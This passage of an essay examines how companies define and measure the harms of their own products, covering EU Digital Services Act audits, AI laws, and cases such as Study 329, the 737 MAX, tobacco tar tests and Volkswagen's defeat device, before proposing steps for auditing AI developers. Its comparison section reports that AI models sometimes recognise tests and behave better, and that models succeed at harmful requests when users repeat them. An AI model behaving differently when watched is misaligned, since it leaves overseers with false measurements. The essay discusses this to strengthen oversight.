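X hired a different firm, BDO, for its second audit, which ran from August 2024 to June 2025. BDO's report, *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, states that X is responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks". BDO warned that a different but acceptable choice of benchmark "can result in materially different measurements". BDO acknowledged the problem unusually clearly, but it didn't say which of X's results would change or by how much.

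BDO's report covered 75 requirements. BDO reached positive conclusions, with or without comments, on 51 of them. It did not test ten because the Commission was investigating them. For the other 14, it checked only the design of X's processes because X reported that no relevant cases had occurred.

One of those 14 was the duty to suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content. X reported no such cases in more than ten months. That could be true, but it depends on what X counts as "frequently" and "clearly illegal". If a company defines these terms narrowly enough, the duty never applies and the auditor has no cases to test.

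X's previous auditor found many failings, while its new auditor, BDO, reached no negative conclusions on the requirements it tested. X may have improved, BDO may have been more lenient, or both. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of ten requirements it did not test, three of which concerned X's public archive of adverts. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes this as the Commission's first major fine under the Act.

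Audit results also improved across the industry. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These shares and "positive with comments" add up to 100%, so they apparently exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. EY reached no conclusion on so many duties for Facebook and Instagram that it gave no overall opinion.

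Some of the improvement is probably real. Platforms had a second year to set up complaint systems and document what they do, and the auditors' comments on missing procedures gave them a list of things to fix. But better-drafted benchmarks could produce the same figures. A company that missed a 48-hour target in the first year can pass in the second by answering faster or by changing the target to 72 hours. KPMG's percentages would be the same in either case, and KPMG audits TikTok, so it has some interest in showing steady progress.

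The results suggest that auditors don't simply approve whatever they see. Negative conclusions on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports rose from 15% to 43%, and 19 of the 23 services got a negative overall opinion. Auditors seem quite willing to fail a company for missing a notification or a deadline, but they have been much less willing to fail one for choosing the wrong deadline.

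### A benchmark from the regulator

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how platforms should protect minors. KPMG expected them to become the main benchmark for that duty in the next audits. Some respondents had proposed this arrangement in 2023, where someone other than the company explains what a vague duty means.

The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's guidelines. Meta said it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. Snapchat added to its assessment the risks of children under 13 getting access to the platform and of criminals recruiting children.

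Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would send people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

The guidelines probably made that conclusion easier to defend, but they don't fully explain it, because FTI had also been the most critical auditor in the first round, before the guidelines existed. An auditor's willingness to disagree with a client may matter as much as the source of the benchmark. Some of the 2026 reports had not come out by 1 December, so it's too early to tell whether other auditors have become stricter.

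Guidelines also don't measure harm. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports compare companies with the Act's requirements and don't show whether users are safe. A platform could introduce every recommended age check and still expose many children to harmful material if the checks work badly or the material reaches children in other ways.

### The case for using the company's definition

The best argument for relying on companies' benchmarks is that somebody has to interpret a vague law, and accountants have no special authority to do it. If EY decided that "timely" meant 24 hours and KPMG decided it meant five days, a company's legal duty would depend on which firm it hired. Only a court can settle what the Act means. The company already needs a rule, because its staff have to know when a complaint is late.

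This is a good reason not to treat an auditor's definition as final, but a weaker reason for the auditor not to have one. Holznagel compares differing interpretations by auditors to those of lower courts, and thinks that disagreement among companies, auditors, regulators and critics can help produce a common standard. An auditor could also report results under both definitions, such as "96% of complaints answered within the company's limit of 72 hours, and 40% within 24 hours". Readers could then see how much the definition affects the result without the auditor having to rule on the law. Like EY's DSA team, financial auditors are not judges, but they routinely test their clients' estimates.

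Publication is the other main defence. Nobody outside Facebook could object to its rule of seven infringements until the first reports revealed it. Chapman wants more standard definitions, but also considers companies' own definitions important for clarifying expectations. Once the definitions are public, the Commission can ask why one platform's limit is three times another's.

But this works only if companies define their terms and publish the definitions. Facebook had no benchmark for how quickly it should handle trusted flaggers' reports. Google and X left the "main parameters" of a recommender system open to interpretation. TikTok's definition of "directly and easily accessible" is blacked out in the public version of its report, so critics can't challenge it. The Act allows companies to remove confidential information, but it's hard to see how a definition of "accessible" could be a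 trade secret.

So the published benchmarks have been useful mainly as evidence about the companies. Readers of the Facebook report learned more from the benchmark itself, the number seven, than from the auditor's conclusion about whether Facebook had met it.

### ChatGPT's first audit

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of its search function. This function will now be subject to risk assessments and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has to comply by the end of December 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

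The first audit period starts when the duties begin to apply, and the auditor has up to a year from then to finish the report. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish it, so the public may not see an audit of ChatGPT until early 2028.

OpenAI's auditor will have access that no outside assessor of ChatGPT has had. The company must provide the data needed for the audit, including personal data, as well as test environments and staff who can explain its systems. The delegated regulation suggests that auditors independently reproduce a system's accuracy figures. An auditor could, for example, have people label a random sample of conversations, including ones OpenAI's classifiers had not flagged, something neither Adler nor the Stanford team could do.

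The auditor will also start from OpenAI's benchmarks. For users' mental well-being, these could well include the taxonomies and classifiers behind the company's estimates of distress. Under the regulation, which specifically mentions chat functions based on language models, the auditor must begin by assessing the company's own controls. If the auditor follows EY's example, it may confirm that ChatGPT follows OpenAI's taxonomy of emotional reliance without asking whether the taxonomy is sound.

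It is also uncertain how many conversations the audit will cover. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and someone who talks to ChatGPT all night about a delusion may never use search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

### Who chooses the instrument under AI laws?

Newer laws written for AI don't copy the DSA's rule about benchmarks, but most of them also leave important choices to the developer.

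| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the tests | Who decides what result is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The developer, within limits | Mostly the developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force since August 2026 | The Commission or its experts | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The developer, usually with external evaluators | The developer |
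| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | The developer, for risks the law defines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | The developer | The developer, for risks the law defines |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | The chatbot's operator | No threshold set |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This should prevent a company from relying on a crude test of its own making. But a developer could still comply by using its own tools if they became standard. If Petri became a standard way to test for deception, Anthropic could meet part of its duty with a tool it had built.

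The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, names four risks they must always assess, including harmful manipulation. This requirement probably explains why OpenAI partly brought back persuasion as a risk category after dropping it. A public list of harms can lead a company to restore a category it removed, but the company still defines the levels at which it considers a risk unacceptable.

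The Code also calls for "independent external evaluators" to test these models, in addition to the developer's own tests. It makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable while few organisations can do the work, but it also means less outside testing where evaluators are scarcest.

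Article 92 gives the Commission the strongest position of any body covered by these laws. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model "including source code". The article doesn't require the evaluators to use the developer's categories or classifiers. The Commission can use this power when the developer's documents don't give it enough information, or to investigate systemic risks. It isn't required to do so, so the power's value depends on whether the Commission has people and tests good enough to use it.

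California's SB 53 requires a large developer of frontier models to publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The law itself defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what score counts as evidence that a model could cause such an incident. It must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any.

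California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, which is an improvement on a voluntary policy. But it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, since a company can't easily break a vague or lenient rule. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has a similar design. It also creates a state office to oversee developers, which could in time gain enough expertise to question their thresholds.

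SB 243, the other California law, comes closest to regulating how companies measure harm. It covers companion chatbots, which people use for something like friendship, and requires their operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This rules out a classifier with no supporting evidence, but the law doesn't name an acceptable method or define "evidence-based". An operator could argue that a questionnaire validated on hospital patients meets the requirement, even if nobody has tested it on chatbot conversations.

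From July 2027, operators must also report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. One operator's classifier detects 800 of them and the other's detects 300, and both operators refer everyone they detect. The second operator will report fewer than half as many referrals because its classifier missed 500 more users, but a reader could easily conclude that its users are in less distress. The law requires operators to describe their protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts, but not to report how many cases those protocols miss.

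## What happened in other industries when manufacturers supplied the measure of harm?

Long before California let chatbot operators choose how to detect suicidal users, companies in older industries had similar control over how their products' harms were measured. A drug company named the side effects in its own trial. Boeing rated how dangerous a fault in its own software would be. Cigarette companies advertised results from a smoking machine that didn't match how people smoke, and Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised official tests.

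These cases are famous because the measures failed, so they can't show how often companies' measures fail. But investigators eventually got raw data, internal records or the products themselves, and could work out in unusual detail what had gone wrong.

### Study 329 and "emotional lability"

Between 1994 and 1998, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with major depression. In the eight-week main phase, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took the older drug imipramine, and 87 took a placebo. The resulting paper, published in 2001 with the psychiatrist Martin Keller as lead author, called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (Doshi 2015). According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a ghostwriter at a medical communications company wrote all the drafts, with limited input from the named authors.

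In a drug trial, doctors first describe each patient's side effects in their own words. Coders then replace each description with a standard term from a dictionary and group the terms under headings such as "respiratory" or "nervous system" so that they can be counted. The dictionary is a harm taxonomy, and the company running the trial often employs the coders. The plan for Study 329 didn't specify a dictionary, and SmithKline Beecham used its own, ADECS, which was derived from one developed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

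Using the ADECS dictionary, the company's coders recorded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a phrase that could also describe a teenager who cries easily, and aggression as "hostility". In *Restoring Study 329*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) recoded the doctors' own words with a different dictionary, without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

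| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The 2015 count found such behaviour in about 12% of the patients on paroxetine and 2% of those on placebo, compared with about 5% and 1% in the 2001 paper. In both, the rate on paroxetine was roughly five times the placebo rate, though a ratio based on one or two placebo patients is very uncertain. The mild term "emotional lability" probably misled doctors more than the missing cases did, because a possible risk was already visible in the 2001 figures to anyone who knew that the term could mean a suicide attempt.

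Corrected labels explain only part of the higher count. Le Noury and colleagues also included events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs, and they single out three cases that others might code differently. Two of the team had also worked for GSK's opponents in lawsuits over paroxetine, one as an expert witness and the other as a paid adviser to a law firm. The team published its worksheets, so anyone who suspects bias can recode the events.

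The 2001 paper also made psychiatric side effects harder to see by grouping them with headaches and dizziness. It reported 115 "nervous system" events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, or about 1.7 times as many per patient. But headaches and dizziness accounted for 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, or 3.8 times as many per patient.

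The paper listed only side effects that more than 5% of patients had. This cutoff can leave out a common problem, because coders can easily split one problem among several terms. If 12% of patients became agitated, and the coders divided them equally among "agitation", "anxiety", "nervousness", "hyperkinesis" and "emotional lability", each term would cover only 2.4% of patients and none would be listed.

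Outsiders took years to find all this. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. GSK put its internal report of the trial online, and later let Le Noury's team read about 77,000 pages of patient records through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time. The team needed about a thousand hours to check the records of 93 patients, a third of the total. GSK has said it does not agree that the 2001 paper was "false, fraudulent or misleading".

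### What a shared dictionary can and can't prevent

Most drug companies, including GSK, now code side effects with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which an international body developed for regulators and the industry. Le Noury and colleagues used it for their reanalysis. MedDRA has terms for suicidal ideation and attempted suicide, and its terms generally stay closer to the doctor's description. For example, it codes a sore throat as "sore throat", while the company had used "pharyngitis", or inflammation of the throat. In someone taking a drug like paroxetine, a sore throat can also be a sign of muscle spasms, a nervous system problem.

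A company that uses a shared dictionary can't easily invent its own euphemisms, and outsiders who have the original descriptions can check its coding. But the dictionary doesn't help outsiders find events that were never entered. The team checked the records of 31 paroxetine patients and found that doctors had noted 159 adverse events, while the company's list contained 136 for the same patients. Twelve of the 23 missing events were psychiatric.

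Coders still have to make choices. MedDRA lets them classify dizziness under either the heart and circulation or the nervous system. Le Noury and colleagues put all of it under the heart and circulation, mainly because the trial's high doses of imipramine probably caused most of it by lowering blood pressure. They acknowledge that some cases, such as dizziness while coming off paroxetine, might belong elsewhere. A company using MedDRA could still split agitation across five terms, leave out anything below 5%, or decide that the drug was not responsible. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, and the trial's doctors attributed only one case to the drug.

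GSK later gave outsiders a larger role in classifying suicidal behaviour. *Clinical Features of Patients With Treatment-Emergent Suicidal Behavior Following Initiation of Paroxetine* (Kraus and Horrigan, 2010) covers 57 trials with 14,911 adult patients. GSK hired Columbia University to provide independent experts, and three of them read a description of each possible event without knowing the drug or the illness. They chose from a short list of codes, such as "suicide attempt" and "self-injurious behavior, intent unknown". The analysis found no overall difference between paroxetine and placebo, but definite suicidal behaviour was more common on paroxetine among adults with major depression.

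An AI developer could easily copy this arrangement by paying outside experts to label conversations without telling them which model was involved. An important weakness is that the experts can classify only the cases someone sends them.

### The 737 MAX hazard rating

The engines of Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used readings from only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) explains that a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

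To get an aircraft certified in the United States, manufacturers usually rate the severity of each possible failure, from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements are for design, procedures and pilot training. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". This rating, two levels below "catastrophic", meant that the failure might reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload.

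Boeing could justify this rating only if pilots reacted quickly and correctly. It assumed that they would immediately notice the stabiliser moving and counteract it, without needing exceptional skill or strength. Boeing used the same assumption for all its models, and based it on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, federal guidelines include the assumption that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds.

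Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, a faulty reading that moved the stabiliser would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test left out most of what would make the failure confusing, so the problem was much easier for the simulator pilots to recognise than it would be on a real flight.

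Boeing also had evidence that pilots could be slower. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) reports that an employee asked in an email whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating. Six internal reports over several years mentioned the result, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA, and CBS News reports that it wasn't required to. The slow response was a good reason to test more pilots under realistic conditions, although one result doesn't show that most pilots would be slow.

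On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS's first unintended command to push the nose down lasted ten seconds. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would have stopped it less than halfway through, but one who needed more than ten would have let it finish. MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot corrected it, and it did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

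A third crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the first crash, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The NTSB found that none of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed. Three crews are a small sample, but they faced the actual failure and all the alarms it set off.

The FAA had accepted Boeing's rating. After the crashes, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that its limitations had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA had also delegated some compliance checks to an organisation within Boeing, an arrangement that the House committee considered an inherent conflict of interest.

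In January 2019, between the two crashes, an FAA office began reviewing the certification of MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020), the office found in its draft that Boeing had met every requirement, but implied that both Boeing and the FAA had made faulty assumptions about pilots' reactions. An audit that checked only for compliance would have passed Boeing. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and the agency never finished it.

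According to HSToday, the FAA itself decided whether the redesigned aircraft complied with regulations, instead of delegating those findings to Boeing. The FAA's list of safety issues to resolve included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the stabiliser. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a failure might cause when they assume pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such assumptions.

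But even after the FAA took the work back, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification, according to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee. Reaction time was the quantity Boeing had previously got wrong.

### Machine-measured tar and nicotine

The US government, rather than the tobacco industry, endorsed the standard method for measuring the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, told manufacturers that they could state how much of each their cigarettes produced if they had tested them with the Cambridge Filter Method. In this test, a machine draws 35 millilitres of smoke from each cigarette over two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette has burned down to a set length.

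The FTC never thought its test matched how people smoked. According to its later account in the Federal Register (2008), no test at the time could accurately imitate human smoking, so the agency chose one that would let smokers compare brands. Most public health officials then believed that less tar meant a lower risk of lung cancer, so giving smokers a standard tar number seemed a sensible way to help them choose.

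The machine could understate how much tar smokers inhaled, because people who are addicted to nicotine and switch to a weaker cigarette tend to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs until they get the dose they need. Suppose the machine takes ten puffs of 35 millilitres, or 350 millilitres in total, and measures 6 milligrams of tar. A smoker who takes 14 puffs of 50 millilitres draws in 700 millilitres. If tar rises in proportion, that smoker gets 12 milligrams.

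Manufacturers also designed cigarettes in ways that widened the gap between the machine's readings and what smokers inhaled. Many "light" cigarettes had rings of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke that reached the machine. The machine left the holes uncovered, but smokers often covered some of them with their lips or fingers, usually without knowing the holes were there.

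Tar ratings fell sharply over the following decades, and companies sold low-rated brands as "light" or "ultra low". But in 2001, experts assembled by the National Cancer Institute found no evidence, in death rates from smoking-related diseases or elsewhere, that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Anyone who looked only at the machine's results would have thought cigarettes were becoming much safer.

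In 2006, a federal judge found that cigarette manufacturers had "internally recognized that low tar cigarettes are not less harmful" and had marketed them as less harmful anyway. Decades earlier, the industry's own research had indicated that lower tar ratings didn't mean smokers took in less smoke, but the companies never gave that research to the FTC. Jon Leibowitz, an FTC commissioner, complained that companies had used the agency's name to imply that the government endorsed the ratings.

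The FTC had doubts about the test long before it acted. It helped arrange a scientific conference on the test in 1994 and proposed changes in 1997. The companies wanted to keep the existing test, but public health agencies caused some of the delay by asking the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008, 42 years after issuing it.

All four major American manufacturers opposed the withdrawal. R.J. Reynolds (2008) argued that such a change after decades under the system would be "fundamentally irrational". The companies said that the public needed a uniform test and that the FTC should at least keep this one until scientists agreed on another. One warned that companies would otherwise choose their own methods and confuse smokers even more. The FTC rejected these arguments because scientists had no date for agreeing on a better test, and because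 smokers were likely to believe that a lower number meant proportionately less tar. Much the same arguments are made for keeping Perspective as a common scale for toxicity, but a common scale helps only if a lower score means less harm.

Nothing immediately replaced the Cambridge Filter Method. Companies could still publish tar ratings that weren't misleading, but they could no longer imply that the FTC had approved the test. The FTC preferred no official number to a misleading one, and it had long wanted a scientific agency to take over. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco the following year.

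### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions test even when someone other than Volkswagen ran it. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory at a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. American regulators used the test to enforce limits on pollutants including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which diesel engines produce in large amounts.

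The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, started the work that exposed the problem, but it wasn't looking for cheating. It wanted to use models sold in the United States to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, according to Thiruvengadam (2019). The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University, which put portable equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The team proposed options costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

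Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove each car on highways, in cities and up and down hills in California, and took one nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. They didn't name the manufacturers, but *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified the two cars with the worst emissions as Volkswagens.

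| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another manufacturer) | No result given | At or below the limit, except for about 10 times the limit on hills |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. Ordinary differences between the two kinds of test don't easily explain this. Only the laboratory test included a cold start, which usually increases NOx emissions, so that difference should have made the road results lower.

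Both Volkswagens had passed at a California state laboratory, whose staff had no reason to favour the company. An independent tester was not enough, because Volkswagen's software could recognise the standard test. The team exposed the gap by using a different test.

The road tests couldn't show that anyone had cheated, though. Car B averaged six times the limit during the long trip, but met the limit when it cruised at a steady speed on flat roads. Even car C exceeded the limit on steep hills. Thompson and colleagues found that car A's NOx emissions rose by 19% to 90% while the car was cleaning its soot filter, and suggested a technical reason. But even a 90% increase can't account for results 15 to 35 times the limit. The team also cautioned that its conclusions applied only to the three cars.

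The team submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen began a voluntary recall that December. On 3 September 2015, its engineers admitted to California's regulators that the cars had a "defeat device", software that ran the emissions controls properly when it detected a test and weakened them in ordinary driving. The road measurements had raised suspicion more than a year earlier, but it took the admission to establish the cause.

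The EU was already preparing to add road tests to its approval process for new cars. In October 2014, the ICCT (2014) published results from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars. Most of the European data came from members of the group planning the new tests. Road tests became compulsory for new models in September 2017. Manufacturers can still design a car with the road test in mind, but this is harder when the hills, traffic and weather vary.

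### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a company can produce misleading test results without trying to. The following AI examples are hypothetical, except that models do sometimes detect that they are being tested.

| Case | What went wrong | How it could happen with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 329 | Coders gave serious events a mild name | A taxonomy labels agreement with a delusion as "supportive tone" |
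| 737 MAX | Engineers relied on an assumption about people's reactions that they had tested only in simplified conditions | A rubric passes any reply that includes a crisis number, assuming that users will call it |
| Cigarettes | The machine didn't behave like a smoker | A benchmark asks each harmful question once, but users rephrase it |
| Volkswagen | The car's software detected the test | A model behaves better when it recognises a test |

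The difference between one attempt and many can be as large for chatbots as it was for cigarettes. If a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting one. The true chance could well be higher, because real users learn from each refusal. The five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study used each prompt once per model, so they would have missed failures that appear only after repeated attempts. Petri's auditor tries repeatedly, so it is better at finding them.

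The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because a model can behave differently in a test without anyone writing a defeat device. A developer that trains a model against its own grader can accidentally create a gap between measured and real behaviour, and a model may learn to tell tests from real use from its training data. An auditor who finds such a gap should not assume that the developer cheated. The remedy is similar whether or not the gap is deliberate. Road tests and the UK AI Security Institute's imitation of Claude Code both make the test harder to tell apart from normal use.

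Government involvement did not prevent these failures. Boeing's assumptions came from FAA guidance, the FTC endorsed the cigarette test, and Volkswagen's cars passed a test that regulators had approved. The EU's AI Act, which asks developers to use standardised tests, could fail in the same way. Standard tests do stop a company from rewriting the test after a bad result. But companies can learn to pass them, and regulators can take a long time to abandon a test they have endorsed, as the FTC did.

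Outsiders can check some AI harms almost as easily as the West Virginia team checked the cars, because anyone can pay for access to a chatbot and test it in a new way. But to find out how often users come to harm, an assessor needs records that only the company holds. Le Noury and colleagues also needed company records, and they could correct the company's coding because the doctors' original words had survived. In their study of real ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues kept the classifiers' labels but not the text, so if a classifier gave something serious a mild label, nobody can go back and correct it.

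The biggest difference is that NOx is much easier to measure than manipulation or emotional dependence. Chemists agree on what NOx is, the law set a limit in grams, and the West Virginia team could check its portable equipment against a laboratory's by measuring the same car with both. When the road results came out at 15 times the limit, it was hard to argue that the team had used the wrong definition of NOx. But in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, even without any cheating, the share of the same answers rated unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97% depending on the scorer.

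If an outside assessor finds eight times as much manipulation as the company did, the company can reply that the assessor's definition includes ordinary persuasion, and it may be right. Suicidal behaviour is easier to classify than manipulation. Le Noury and colleagues had a few debatable cases, but most of the doctors' descriptions were clear enough to code easily.

Some AI harms are easier to verify, as NOx emissions are. Steven Adler could check ChatGPT's claim that it had reported itself to OpenAI by asking the company. If a model writes a program that steals passwords, an assessor can run it on a test machine to see what it does. For manipulation, the assessor would have to publish its definition and the disputed cases along with the rate. Readers could then judge how much of the gap between that rate and the company's comes from the definition and how much from what the company's classifier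 missed.

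## How can an auditor check a developer's tool before relying on it?

Financial auditors have long had to check figures that only their client can easily calculate. A bank, for example, has to estimate how many of its loans will never be repaid. It knows its borrowers better than outsiders do, and it usually prefers a low estimate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has a standard for auditing such estimates, and much of it could also be used to check a developer's estimates of harm.

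### Three ways to test an estimate

The PCAOB's *AS 2501* lets an auditor test the company's process, develop an independent expectation of the figure, use evidence from later events, or combine these approaches. For the bank, this could mean checking its method and records, making a separate estimate, or waiting a few months to see which borrowers stop paying.

An auditor who tests the company's process has to evaluate its methods, data and significant assumptions. An assumption is usually significant if a small change in it would greatly affect the estimate, or if it is open to manipulation. For a rare harm, a classifier's specificity meets both criteria. A system that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania even if nobody had either condition.

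The auditor must also ask why a company changed its method, and whether a series of changes has biased the result. Suppose a developer revises a classifier five times, each time for a plausible reason, and each revision lowers the reported rate of harm by 10%. An auditor who looked at each revision separately might approve all five, even though together they lower the reported rate by 41% with no change in the model or its users.

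An auditor can use some of the company's own methods or data to form an independent expectation, but must then test those too. Running a developer's classifier on new conversations is therefore only partly independent. The expectation can be a range, but every value in it must be reasonable, so an auditor can't approve a figure just by making the range very wide.

Later events are the hardest evidence to use with AI. A loan default is recorded, but a chatbot user's withdrawal from friends may not be. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This is evidence that some harm reaches clinics, but an auditor can't use it to test a developer's classifier without matching the patients to their conversations. By the time a case reaches a clinic or a court, the developer may also have replaced the model.

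How much of this an auditor can do depends on access.

| | Public access | Research access | Regulator's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the company's process | Read published definitions and run released classifiers | Also check the classifier on conversations that users or the company share | Also inspect unpublished definitions, old versions and internal error tests |
| Develop an independent expectation | Measure harm in test conversations | Measure harm in shared conversations | Measure harm in a random sample of real use |
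| Use later events | Court filings and news reports | Surveys and follow-up of people who consent | Complaints and incident reports, matched to conversations where the law allows |

An auditor with only public access can find out how a chatbot responds to a suicidal message, but not how many users send one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in the most thorough outside assessments now done, assessors work for a few weeks and accept most of what the company says without checking it. They guess that such an assessment costs $300,000 to $600,000. An audit lasting several months, with more internal records, might cost $1 million or more and could detect whether a company had picked its most favourable results. Steven Adler is one of the paper's many authors. Others work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR, so they have some interest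 in promoting audits.

PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) reports that its inspectors keep finding some financial auditors of smaller companies who break their profession's rules by only asking management questions or redoing management's arithmetic. It also warns that auditors can anchor on the client's figure and give too little weight to evidence against it. Someone auditing an AI developer would make the same mistake if they ran the developer's classifier on the developer's data, got the same number, and called it verified.

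### A procedure in seven steps

1. Fix the claim and the tool's version before scoring anything. The auditor should record the judge model, its settings and instructions, the rubric, the threshold and the rule for combining labels, all of which Khan and Hadfield-Menell also want evaluators to publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance, so that nobody can choose the metric after seeing the results. The auditor should also confirm that the model being tested is the one the public uses.

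2. Compare the developer's definition with the harm at issue. OpenAI's taxonomy of emotional reliance looks for signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It might not cover a happily married user who lets ChatGPT make every decision. The auditor can write 20 or 30 borderline cases and ask people to sort them under both definitions. Any case they sort differently is one the tool may get wrong even if it works exactly as designed.

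3. Have people label a sample of conversations without seeing the tool's answers. If the definitions differ, they should label each conversation under both. A harmful conversation that meets the auditor's definition but not the company's shows that the company's definition is too narrow. One that meets both and still goes unflagged is the classifier's mistake.

4. Estimate recall and specificity separately for each language, user group and model. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because a tool that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time if one conversation in a thousand is harmful. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the same warning about judges that accept almost every answer. Measuring a recall of around 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 harmful cases, so ten languages would need about 600. If the auditor can afford only English, the claim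 should cover only English.

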